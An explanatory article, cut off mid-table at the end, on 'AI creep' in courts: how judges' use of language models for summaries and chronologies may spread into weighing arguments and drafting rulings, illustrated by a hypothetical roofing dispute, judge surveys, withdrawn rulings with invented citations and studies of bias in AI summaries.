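# AI creep in professional judgement: how reliance on AI for small tasks can spread to the decisions themselves

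## What is AI creep, and why do judges worry about it?

AI creep is the gradual, unplanned spread of reliance on artificial intelligence from routine tasks to the decisions that a professional should make personally. The concern is mainly about large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text on request, because the same tool that shortens a document can also assess an argument or write a judgment. Judges are a natural test case because the law requires them to decide cases personally, yet most of the work before a decision is reading and writing. Whether AI creep happens in courts, and how much, is an open empirical question.

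A café owner sues a roofer for £38,000. He relaid her flat roof in the spring, it leaked in the autumn, and the water ruined her kitchen. He says she told him to leave out the second waterproof layer to save money. The judge has nine witness statements and a box of emails and invoices to read, and four other trials that month.

The judge begins by asking a language model to summarise the statements. She compares two of the summaries with the originals and finds them good. She does not check the summary of the statement by the roofer's apprentice, who said that the owner had asked whether there was a cheaper way. In the summary, the owner asked for a cheaper job. Next the judge has the tool build a chronology. The apprentice placed the conversation "around the start of March", but the chronology gives 1 March, the day before the roofer sent a revised quotation, so the quotation looks like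 a reply to the owner's request. The judge then has the tool list the issues, which are whether the parties agreed on a single layer, whether the missing layer caused the leak, and what the damage cost. The list omits a question the owner raised in one line of her own statement, whether the roofer should have warned her that a single layer would not last.

The judge then asks the tool how strong each side's arguments are on the listed issues. It rates the roofer's case as stronger on the first issue, largely because of the order of events in the chronology. She thinks it over and agrees. Since she now knows how she wants to decide, she has the tool draft the ruling, corrects a name, softens a paragraph about the owner's honesty, and signs it.

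It is hard to identify a step at which the judge handed over any of the decision. A human assistant might have prepared the summaries and the chronology. She was free to add to the list of issues. She asked for an assessment of the arguments as she might have asked a colleague, and she had a view by the time she wanted a draft. But nobody decided the question about the warning, and her view on the first issue rests on a date that no witness gave. The ruling may still be right, but she worked out much less of it than her signature implies. In a real court, the five steps might come months apart, with the judge adding each one after the last had gone well.

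Lawyers use "merits" to mean the substance of a case, which includes what happened, what the law requires and who should win. Summarising, building a chronology, searching and correcting language are routine tasks, while assessing the arguments and drafting the ruling concern the merits. Listing the issues falls between the two, because framing the questions is part of deciding the case. Deference means adopting an AI output as one's own conclusion without forming an independent view. The café judge would deny that she deferred. She did think about the answer, but only after seeing the tool's assessment.

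Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an external aid, as she did with the nine statements. In itself it is as harmless as writing a shopping list. If after fifty good summaries she stops comparing any of them with the originals, that is automation complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. If she had rejected the tool's view of the first issue, her decision would have been an override. An override is not good in itself, because the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To do that, a judge must be able to tell the difference. She can check a date against a statement in a minute, but she has nothing similar against which to check a weighing of two people's evidence.

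### What counts as creep

AI creep is the gradual, unplanned spread of AI use from routine tasks towards the merits of a case. Each extension is small compared with the last, and neither the judge nor the court chose the end point. A judge who goes from ten AI summaries a month to a hundred relies on the tool more, but this is not AI creep if she still reads the evidence that matters and reasons from it herself. Because the spread is unplanned, a conscientious judge might be no safer from it than a lazy one. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns that AI's usefulness makes its dangers easy to overlook, as Irish Legal News reported in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

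AI creep differs from open delegation, in which people choose, wisely or not, to give work to AI deliberately and in public. A parliament could pass a law that has software decide small consumer disputes, and voters could argue about it beforehand. On a smaller scale, a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, told the parties in a 2025 ruling on the disclosure of documents that he had used AI in producing it. *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, an article in Legal Futures, quotes his explanation that the matter suited AI because he was deciding on the papers, without a hearing, and nobody's honesty was in question.

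A single unchecked error is not creep either. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case seems a poor example of creeping delegation, although *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?*, an undated page from the behavioural-science consultancy The Decision Lab, presents it as a vivid one. One bad filing cannot show a gradual spread, and the page says only that AI "may have" entered the lawyers' work as a drafting aid. Creep can also happen from start to finish without an error, if every output is accurate but the judge has stopped deciding.

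The closest concept to AI creep is function creep, the use of a tool for purposes it was not adopted for. In Judicature's *AI in the Courts*, the American legal scholars Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman list it among their serious concerns about AI. For example, a court might buy transcription software and later use it to flag hesitant witnesses. Function creep and AI creep can overlap, but "research and drafting" is such a broad purpose that a court could hardly use a language model bought for it in a way that falls outside it. The café judge stays within that purpose at all five steps, while her own share of the work shrinks.

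AI creep is a change over time, so counting users can't show that it has happened. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that more than 60% of 112 US federal judges in a Northwestern University survey had used at least one AI tool in their work. One of the survey's co-authors, Judge Xavier Rodriguez, uses AI for everything from timelines to draft rulings, but says he asks for the draft only after he has decided. Using AI for many tasks doesn't in itself mean that a judge has given up the decision, and researchers would have to observe the same judges over months or years to find out whether one leads to the other.

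### The phrase and its relatives

It is unclear who first used "AI creep" in this sense, or when, but the idea is older than today's tools. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) sketched a graph in which judicial reliance on human judgement falls over the years while reliance on AI legal reasoning rises above it. The curves were postulated without data, and the paper acknowledged that more reliance on AI need not mean less on human judgement.

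The nearest published definition is The Decision Lab's "delegation creep", a steady expansion of what people and organisations let automated systems do, from low-stakes support towards decisions that call for judgement. This is broader than the definition used here. Its examples include Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records by computer and sent people demands for debts they often did not owe. But The Decision Lab says the agency expected its staff to rely on the system's output, so the case looks more like staff following an instruction than gradually changing their habits.

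*GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), written by a university teacher in EDUCAUSE Review, describes much the same idea, based on the teacher's observation of a class. Students begin by using AI as a writing assistant and end as intermediaries for its text. "AI workload creep" means nearly the opposite, since a judge affected by it would check too much. *AI Workload Creep*, from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, uses the term for the extra checking and correcting that people take on once AI has sped up the first draft.

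### Two warnings from the bench

Two senior British judges described something close to AI creep within weeks of each other in 2026, though neither used the phrase. In June, as President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, Dame Victoria Sharp (2026) gave a lecture on judicial independence called *Without Fear or Favour*. She accepted that judges may properly use AI to summarise, translate and manage large quantities of documents, but she saw a difference in kind between assistance and influence. She worried less about a crude mistake than about "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". The three-item list in the café case is one such formulation, since it is tidy and plausible but leaves out the question of the warning. Psychologists call the influence of a first figure or formulation on later judgement anchoring. Sharp also spoke of automation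 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, which she thought especially dangerous in a judge. She cited no experiments for either point.

Sharp's most quoted words, "gradual drift", refer to her fear that courts as a whole, and not just individual judges, could come to depend on a few proprietary systems that outside companies control and update unseen. She called this system capture. The drift would run through "standardised prompts, standardised summaries, standardised risk scores, and eventually standardised dispositions", a disposition being the order that ends a case. The sequence resembles the five steps, but the mechanism is different. The café judge relies more and more on a tool, whereas a judge in Sharp's scenario might never go beyond the first step and still receive the same framing as every colleague, from the same supplier. News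 reports of the lecture tended to leave out this distinction; The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* (2026) is one example.

In the lecture, Sharp said that it would be irresponsible not to use AI, but the tasks she listed as ones it might assist with included identifying issues, which is where an attractive formulation could have its narrowing effect. It seems, then, that naming tasks isn't enough to separate assistance from influence. The South African judge Ingrid Opperman drew a similar line, between AI as an assistant and AI as a decision-maker or final verifier, in a ruling that ITWeb discussed in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. Her distinction is clear at the extremes, but the café judge's third and fourth steps fall somewhere between them.

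In *AI and Civil Justice*, a keynote address to an Oxford conference in May, Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, began with jobs at the edges of a case, such as summarising files and checking grammar. For these he could agree "up to a point" with Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, that AI is just a tool. (Vos expects AI to enter every aspect of judges' work (*Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, 2026).) But Briggs thought it quite plausible that agentic AI, which carries out a chain of tasks on its own, could soon take on the whole process of reaching a decision and writing the first draft of the judgment. He asked whether litigants would still be getting the human decision that the public expects if the judge only approved the plan and reviewed the draft. He also asked whether a judge who had become "a reviewer rather than an initiator"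 would keep the skills of judging.

He left both questions open. The second concerns deskilling, the loss of a professional's unaided ability through lack of practice. It affects the first because a review is only as good as the reviewer's ability to spot errors. Another Supreme Court justice, Lord Sales, also sees the gradual loss of that ability as the long-term danger, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish account of an investigation by British journalists.

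Briggs described somebody choosing to give an AI system the whole process, which is not itself creep. The café judge reaches much the same position without that choice. Briggs's history of court computerisation, though, shows how an institution can drift. In 2015 the courts brought in electronic filing under hastily drafted "pilot" rules, which stayed in force for almost ten years. This time Briggs wants the thinking done first, along with complete openness about how far AI assists or replaces judges, because he regards the extent of replacement as a "democratic question" for the public and the taxpayer. He guesses that people might let a robot decide a quarrel over a second-hand kettle but would want a human where their home, their liberty or their children were at stake. Through creep, AI would come to replace judges before anybody had asked the public how far it should.

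### Why caseloads make the question urgent

According to Sharp, the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, had 80,203 open cases at the end of December 2025, more than double the number in 2019, and 21,002 of them had been open for a year or more. Juries decide guilt in Crown Court trials, so this backlog creates little direct opportunity for AI-drafted rulings. It matters mainly because it affects funding for other courts. Briggs expects the criminal courts to get scarce funds first, and the civil courts lost their annual surplus of about £100 million in the pandemic.

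Meanwhile he foresees a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims from people without lawyers, who can now get a passable claim from a chatbot for little or nothing. An AI system can draft a claim in seconds, far less time than a judge needs to read it. Single claims to the Employment Tribunals rose by 39% in 2025/26 while the number of cases disposed of fell by 12%, according to Ministry of Justice statistics cited in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026). In the US federal courts, filings by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, were 62% higher in fiscal 2025 than in 2019, as Law360 reported in *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*. Law360 acknowledged that it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, but one judge in Washington state told its podcast that a litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now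 file ten in twenty minutes.

Briggs thinks that the courts will inevitably respond with AI of their own, and that using it only for peripheral tasks will not raise productivity nearly enough. Together, these predictions are the strongest reason to expect creep. If summaries and chronologies save too little time, a judge with a full caseload has a reason to use AI for the work where the remaining savings lie, which is analysing the arguments and writing the judgment.

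Official plans do not go so far. The Justice Gap reported that the tools for judges the British government described in June 2026 would help identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. Sharp complained that technology tempts governments because it promises visible throughput without the cost of more judges, courtrooms and staff. Those would require public money, and a robot court for kettle disputes would presumably require legislation, but a judge can let a tool do one more step than it did last month without either.

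## How much of a judge's work does AI already do?

American federal judges who use AI mostly use it to find law and get through documents. Very few report using it to write orders or reach decisions. The best evidence comes from a Northwestern University survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 502 of 1,738 serving judges, taking about 29% of each of four groups: bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle preliminary matters and some smaller cases), district judges (who run most federal trials) and appeal judges. They emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

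The response rate was 33.7% among bankruptcy judges but 11.8% among appeal judges. Only six appeal judges answered, so the survey is almost useless for appeals. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way. That accounts for chance in which judges were sampled, but not for the possibility that the 390 judges who didn't reply use AI more or less than those who did.

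Only 22.4% of the respondents used an AI tool weekly or daily in their judicial work, and 38.4% had never used any. The figure of more than 60% who had used one at least once is less reliable than it seems. In a later question about tasks, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using a named tool, three of them weekly. Those fifteen may have answered carelessly, thought occasional use not worth mentioning, or not thought of the tool as AI. The researchers chose not to define AI, and the most widely used tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database that American lawyers have relied on for decades. AI added to a familiar product can become part of a judge's work without anybody deciding to adopt it.

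The answers about tasks, in rough order from routine to substantive, fall away well before the merits:

| Task | Judges reporting it (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing files, transcribing | 5 | 4.5% |
| Reviewing, summarising or analysing documents, including chronologies | 35 | 31.8% |
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
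| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2 | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Judges could tick several tasks. Jaitley and colleagues also give a combined figure of 10.9% for "decision making", but it includes judges who use AI to prepare questions for a hearing. The two judges who ticked "make decisions" could have meant anything from deciding the outcome of a case to setting the order of a day's hearings.

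About a quarter of the judges named a single task, and 8.2% named four or more. The researchers surveyed these judges only once, so the results don't show whether the second group started with fewer tasks and gradually added more. Some of them may have taken up all their uses in the same week. Repeating the survey would reveal more if the researchers also asked what the judges still read themselves.

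The answers are also self-reported. A judge who relies on AI more than she realises will underreport her use, and judges know even less about their staff's use. They reported more AI legal research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and some admitted not knowing what their clerks were doing.

### Reading the file

In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025), a judge in Texas, describes using AI in a trial over a state election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His chambers searched the record for exhibits and testimony on a platform provided by a company called Merlin. As an experiment, he also compared the tool's summaries with those of his staff. When he asked how kerbside voting works for people who cannot enter a polling station, it answered within seconds, with links to the transcript. He found the answer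 a little more general than his intern's and used it as a starting point for locating the evidence.

Rodriguez did not mention one difference between the two summaries. The intern wrote that the process could take upwards of 45 minutes. The AI summary left out the wait, but said that election workers were trained and that kerbside voting was about as secure as voting indoors. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rodriguez had asked the intern to work from one witness on one day, while the tool drew on several. Still, even if both summaries were accurate, a judge who read only one could start with a different idea of what voters faced than a judge who read only the other.

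AI also makes plain errors. One judge in the Northwestern survey said a colleague's AI summary of a transcript had included a witness who never testified.

Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, told the parties that he had used AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal. The underlying dispute involved eleven appeals about tax planning through trusts in New Zealand and Mauritius, with about £15 million at stake. McNall had to decide only whether HMRC, the tax authority, should hand over more documents. He had five written submissions with their enclosures: the taxpayers' application, HMRC's response, a reply, a further submission from HMRC, and another reply.

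The judge wrote that he had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents, and not at all for legal research. The judiciary's guidance of April 2025 had directed judges to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they reach through their own secure system so that what they enter stays private. He thought the matter suited AI partly because it was a discrete question of case management and he could decide it on paper. His reasons concern the kind of question and evidence, and have little to do with the sum in dispute.

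McNall wrote little about how he checked the summaries, only that he had treated them as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025), took this to mean that he had read the documents independently. He may well have, but he did not say so, and he could instead have sampled passages or looked up the points that seemed to matter.

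The method matters because his ruling depended on details. He doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents for 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, and partly because some correspondence seemed inconsistent with what HMRC was said to have claimed in the appeals. He ordered a further search and departed from the tribunal's usual rule by requiring HMRC to disclose documents that hurt its own case. He evidently saw those details, but if a summary had left out the eight documents, he could have checked every sentence of it against the original and found nothing wrong.

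McNall insisted that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own. Nothing in the decision suggests otherwise, but a published decision could not prove his claim. As Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out, he had no express duty to mention AI, so searching published rulings will not show how many other judges work the same way.

### Preparing for the hearing

A judge can go from having AI summarise a file to having it assess the file just by rewording the request. Rodriguez told Wu that he usually starts preparing by giving the court filings to an AI tool, which returns a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. The timeline alone would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour. Before the hearing, he might also ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument.

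He gave the example of an age discrimination case in which one side asks him to rule without a trial. He would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify any statements that appear discriminatory. This takes the form of a search, but whether a remark is discriminatory is close to the question the court has to answer, and the judge may never see the remarks that the tool does not return.

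Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and that the tool is an extra set of eyes. If he has already read the record, an AI list of weaknesses can add to what he noticed, but if he reads the list first, it may determine what he looks for. Wu says the AI timeline usually comes at the beginning.

Other judges describe similar uses. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that his court uses its tool to analyse the law in the parties' pleadings, and that the output states whether a point is good law. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used AI during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. Federal judges have also been trying AI for jury instructions and procedural histories.

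Most legal research tools link to the cases they cite, so a judge can quickly spot an invented one. It takes longer to notice that the tool has misread a real case. A 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites found mistakes in 17% to 33% of answers from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools, although both companies say their products have improved significantly since.

One judge who told Jaitley and colleagues that they permit AI in chambers wrote that it could be a sensible way to get "a first cut at the answer" when discussing an issue with staff. Another lets clerks use it for research but not "to reason or write for us". Both ticked "permitted", so the number of chambers that permit AI doesn't show how closely it is involved in deciding the merits of cases.

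### Writing the ruling

Rodriguez is one of the few judges who have said publicly that they draft rulings with AI. He had written earlier, in *Judging AI*, that he "did not (and will not currently)" use it to draft orders he would file. But by April 2026, according to Wu, he sometimes did, in areas of law he knew particularly well and only after deciding the case.

This judge's reported use of AI moved towards the merits within about a year, but that is weak evidence of AI creep. He had tested the tools first, he had allowed for later changes from the start by saying "currently", and he told a national newspaper what he was doing. All of this looks more like a considered choice than an unplanned drift. However, a careful judge taking one more step after the previous one went well also fits the café example. Outsiders cannot tell whether he still makes up his mind at the same stage as before.

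His own experiment helps explain why he decides first. He had written his findings in the election case the traditional way, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that they ran to 130 pages. After publishing them, he asked Merlin's tool, then running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write an opinion on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of postal ballots violated the right to free speech.

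Rodriguez judged only two or three of the tool's twelve pages relevant. The rest dealt with other parts of the election law and with parties who were not challenging the restriction, some of whom had left the case. The draft applied strict scrutiny, the same legal test he had used. But the two sides had disagreed about the test, and Rodriguez suspected that the tool had adopted the plaintiffs' version because they had filed more briefs. If he was right, a judge who compared only the conclusions would have been reassured by an agreement that resulted from the number of briefs rather than from the law.

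For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked for findings of fact only, named the parties to cover, and requested "factual conclusions showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech. The ten-page result impressed him, but the prompt had already stated the conclusion. Rodriguez acknowledged that he had to build some of his own judgements into it, which he could do because he had already decided the case. A draft made this way leaves the decision with the judge, but it doesn't test that decision, because the judge has told the tool which conclusion to support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. A current one would probably do much better on the first, open-ended request, which would remove one practical reason for deciding before asking.

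Patterson and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, also told Wu that they draft with AI only after they have decided, and that the draft is a starting point, much like a template for a routine order. Patterson described going back to add relevant facts, case law and findings. That seems harmless for routine orders, but in a contested case it could mean that the judge assembles the reasons after the AI has written the text that depends on them.

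Some judges have begun to teach others how to draft with AI. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) is a guide to drafting in stages with generative AI, based on Schlegel's practice as an appeal judge in Louisiana. He says he wants to leave wisdom and independent judgement with the human. He calls the guide "a starting point" because he expects the practice to develop.

A judge who is open about using AI can still come under suspicion for it. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) discusses an appeal ruling in which Judge Edith Jones accused Rodriguez of "shoddy hypothetical analysis". In a footnote, she cited a newspaper interview in which he described using AI on some aspects of a Texas election case, though she conceded that it was uncertain whether this was the same case. Rodriguez says he began his drafting experiment only after he had published the findings it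 concerned, but neither Jones nor the parties could have confirmed that from the text of a ruling.

### Tools that courts choose

So far judges have mostly taken up AI on their own initiative, but courts have started to supply tools. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot of an AI tool that the start-up Learned Hand makes specifically for judges. The pilot is limited for now to certain civil motions. Jessner, who is testing the tool there, told Wu that she uses it to find the controlling authorities on a subject and then asks it more specific questions. Learned Hand says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use the tool. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to provide AI tools to the federal courts, and Rodriguez is working towards a generative AI tool for his district that other federal courts might adopt, according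 to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

A pilot with a fixed term and a list of permitted motions starts out as the opposite of creep. Creep could still begin if the list grows without anyone deciding that it should. Restricting the tool to certain motions also does not limit how much of the work on each motion the judge gives to it.

Courts elsewhere have deliberately gone further. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe national and local initiatives in which software finds cases and, in some contexts, drafts judgments. They contrast these initiatives with the cautious, fragmented approach of American courts, which they attribute partly to early experience with risk assessment tools. These programs score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date.

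AI has gone furthest in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, offer an AI arbitrator, which began with construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts the award, the equivalent of a judgment, and a human arbitrator reviews it. The human is then a reviewer rather than an initiator, which is what Lord Briggs worried about. The parties know this when they sign up, so it is open delegation and not creep. Even so, the value of the review depends on how closely the arbitrator examines a draft that may look sound.

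### Rulings that went wrong

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with the help of AI. After Senator Chuck Grassley asked questions, both judges explained themselves in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office.

The first ruling came in a securities case in New Jersey. According to Neals (2025), a law school intern used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission or telling anyone. Judge Julien Neals had a policy against this, but he had only communicated it orally. An early draft of the opinion went onto the public docket on 30 June without the usual review. The errors came to light three weeks later, when the defence lawyers wrote to the court.

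In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as "a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Here too, the court issued an unreviewed draft. The order went out on 20 July, and the court replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction.

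Between them, the two orders misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate maintained that the mistakes in his order did not affect its core legal reasoning or the outcome. That would be hard to accept if his order misquoted state law, because the dispute was about a state law. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court set aside the preliminary injunction he had since granted against the same law and gave the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

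The letters are the judges' own accounts, written under political pressure. They are dated one day apart and say, in almost the same words, that an early draft skipped several levels of review and should never have reached the docket. If that is right, both chambers failed to check a draft, and neither judge let AI decide a case. Wingate's account still shows how few steps can separate a routine task from the text of a ruling. The clerk asked for a synthesis of what was on the docket, and the court issued an order containing invented material.

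Neals has since put his ban in writing, and Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printouts of the cited cases attached. The intern in New Jersey had used AI despite an oral ban, and about a quarter of the judges in the Northwestern survey had no official policy on AI. Even under a strict ban, some AI use remains. Both chambers check citations with software that contains AI, although the clerks are supposed to verify its work, and Neals observed that AI features are now unavoidable in common research tools.

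In two Georgia cases, a judge failed to check what a party had supplied. In one, a state appeals court overturned a divorce decree after discovering that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, as the ABA Journal reported in *How do judges use generative AI*. The husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, and sign it if they are satisfied with it.

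The same thing happened in a race discrimination dispute involving the Henry County school district. A judge refused to dismiss three lawsuits by former employees and signed an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had written. The school district appealed, and in June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals found that the order relied on at least one invented case. The court called the lawyer's submission "troubling" and the judge's failure to notice "regrettable", according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The court reversed parts of the decision and told the judge to reconsider the federal discrimination claims.

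Nothing in that report suggests that the trial judge used AI. The judge relied on a lawyer, and would have made the same mistake if the lawyer had invented the case unaided. Rodriguez similarly argues in *Judging AI* that judges could copy uncritically from the winning party's brief long before they had chatbots. AI can make the habit more dangerous, because it lets a lawyer produce convincing false authority without meaning to. One judge who answered Jaitley and colleagues has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, and reported being unlikely to spot invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out.

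The known failures generally surfaced through the opposing party or an appeal. An opponent has good reason to look for fake citations and can check one in minutes. CBS News cites researcher Damien Charlotin's count of more than 1,600 incidents of AI hallucination in courts and arbitrations worldwide, but such a count would not include a judge who signed an accurate AI draft without forming her own view.

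## How can an AI summary influence the decision that follows?

A summary can influence a decision even if every sentence in it is true, because its writer, human or AI, has to leave out most of the evidence, choose words for disputed facts, and put something first. A judge who reads only the summary, or reads it first and skims the rest, starts from a version of the case that she did not choose. Going on to read all the evidence with an open mind may undo the effect. Since this influence can occur in a single case, it is not AI creep in itself. But a judge who uses AI only for routine tasks may already be letting it affect her decisions on the merits.

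In the café case, suppose that three of the nine witnesses deal with how the roof ended up with one waterproof layer:

- The apprentice heard the owner ask whether there was a cheaper way. The roofer said he could do the job with one layer, and she answered, "You're the expert." The apprentice heard nobody mention leaks.
- The café's manager says the owner told her that evening that she had saved £900 on the roof.
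- A clerk at the builders' merchant says the roofer cancelled half of his order for waterproof membrane on 27 February.

Here is one accurate summary:

> The owner asked whether there was a cheaper way. The roofer suggested a single layer, and she didn't object. That evening she told her manager that she had saved £900.

And here is another:

> On 27 February the roofer cancelled half of his membrane order. Around the start of March he told the owner that he could do the job with one layer. She replied that he was the expert. The apprentice heard no warning about leaks.

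Someone who reads the first summary is more likely to find that the owner chose the single layer to save money, while someone who reads the second is more likely to find that the roofer had already made up his mind and the owner relied on his advice.

### What the summary leaves out

The two summaries differ mainly in which facts they include. The first omits the cancelled order. There may be an innocent explanation for it, but the judge can't ask the roofer for one unless she knows about the order. The second omits the £900. She can find either omission only by reading the statements in full, in which case the summary has saved her little time.

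AI summaries often leave out the qualifications that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. Three of the ten models tested turned limited findings into broader ones in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a sweeping generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Witness statements are full of similar qualifications, such as the "around the start of March" that the chronology turned into 1 March. The study's results may not apply to witness statements, though, and a careful check could catch a dropped qualification. It is harder to measure how often AI leaves an important fact out of an otherwise accurate legal summary, because lawyers first have to agree on which facts are important.

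*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT would take account of facts that ought to change a legal recommendation. The researchers had it write more than 140,000 memos on whether to prosecute, based on 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspects' names to look for racial bias, and made a second version of each report with a legal flaw, ranging from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search. Each memo came with a score from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 meant filing charges.

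The suspect's race changed the score by less than half a point. The planted flaws had less effect than a lawyer would expect. When the researchers gave detailed instructions and said they were acting for the defence, the average score was about 74 without a planted flaw. A minor or moderate flaw lowered it by only four to six points, and a severe flaw lowered it by about 35, to below 50. With brief instructions, the average stayed above 50 even when the flaw was severe. In one shoplifting case, the memo counted leaving without paying against the suspects, although the report mentioned them "paying for the items". Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text in which charging documents and police accounts far outnumber records of dropped cases.

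The study is weaker evidence of a lean towards prosecution than its main result suggests. It used the long-outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo. The defence instructions asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a memo that predicted charges did not necessarily recommend them. A high average also means little unless we know how many of the 20 arrests human prosecutors would have charged. The weak response to the planted flaws is better evidence, because it compares each report with an altered version of itself.

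Narrower tasks may leave less room for slant. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that checks whether debt claims meet set requirements when the defendant has not responded. The researchers ran 155 cases eight times each, with names suggesting different races and genders, and the tool's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. They think asking factual questions and requiring the tool to support its answers with quotations helped. But they tested only for bias linked to names, and a tool without that bias could still miss the same important fact in every defendant's file.

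### How the summary words a disputed fact

The wording of an AI summary can influence a judge's decision. For example, "she raised no objection" and "she replied that he was the expert" could describe the same remark. The first suggests consent and the second suggests trust in his advice, and an owner's claim may depend on which it was. A judge who asks for a neutral summary may unknowingly get one side's wording, particularly if that side wrote most of the file.

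Researchers who build software to predict court decisions usually take the facts of each case from the judgment itself. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that these accounts often lean towards guilt, although the software treats them as neutral. A model that summarises a police file could also treat a slanted account as neutral.

AI may also have written the original account, as American police officers have begun to use language models to draft their reports. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law review article by Ferguson, describes officers filling in a few blanks and submitting the edited draft as the official narrative. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* explains that such a report is often the only official record of an incident and can affect decisions on detention and plea bargains.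 If a court later uses AI to summarise the file, one model will be condensing wording chosen by another.

A model can also add its own slant. In the memo experiment, more than 40% of the memos written for a prosecutor under detailed instructions mentioned public safety, although the offences were minor and the reports gave no criminal records. *The biased co-counsel* found that an AI system writing defence arguments gave defendants stereotyped motives, attributing women's actions to vulnerability in relationships, men's to calculated opportunism and trans women's to ideological agendas. Both studies asked for advocacy or a recommendation, so they do not show how often such language appears in a plain summary.

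In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A judge who accepts an AI tool's phrases while drafting is doing much the same thing, and the experiment suggests that she could come to agree with what she has accepted. The effect may be weaker for judges, who have more training and more at stake than the study's participants and must answer the losing side's arguments.

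### What comes first and last

Even when two summaries contain the same facts, their order may matter. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In some trials they also gave a provisional rating after the first half. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, later ran the same cases on two OpenAI models. The average final ratings were:

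| Who rated | Provisional rating? | Incriminating half first | Incriminating half last |
|---|---|---|---|
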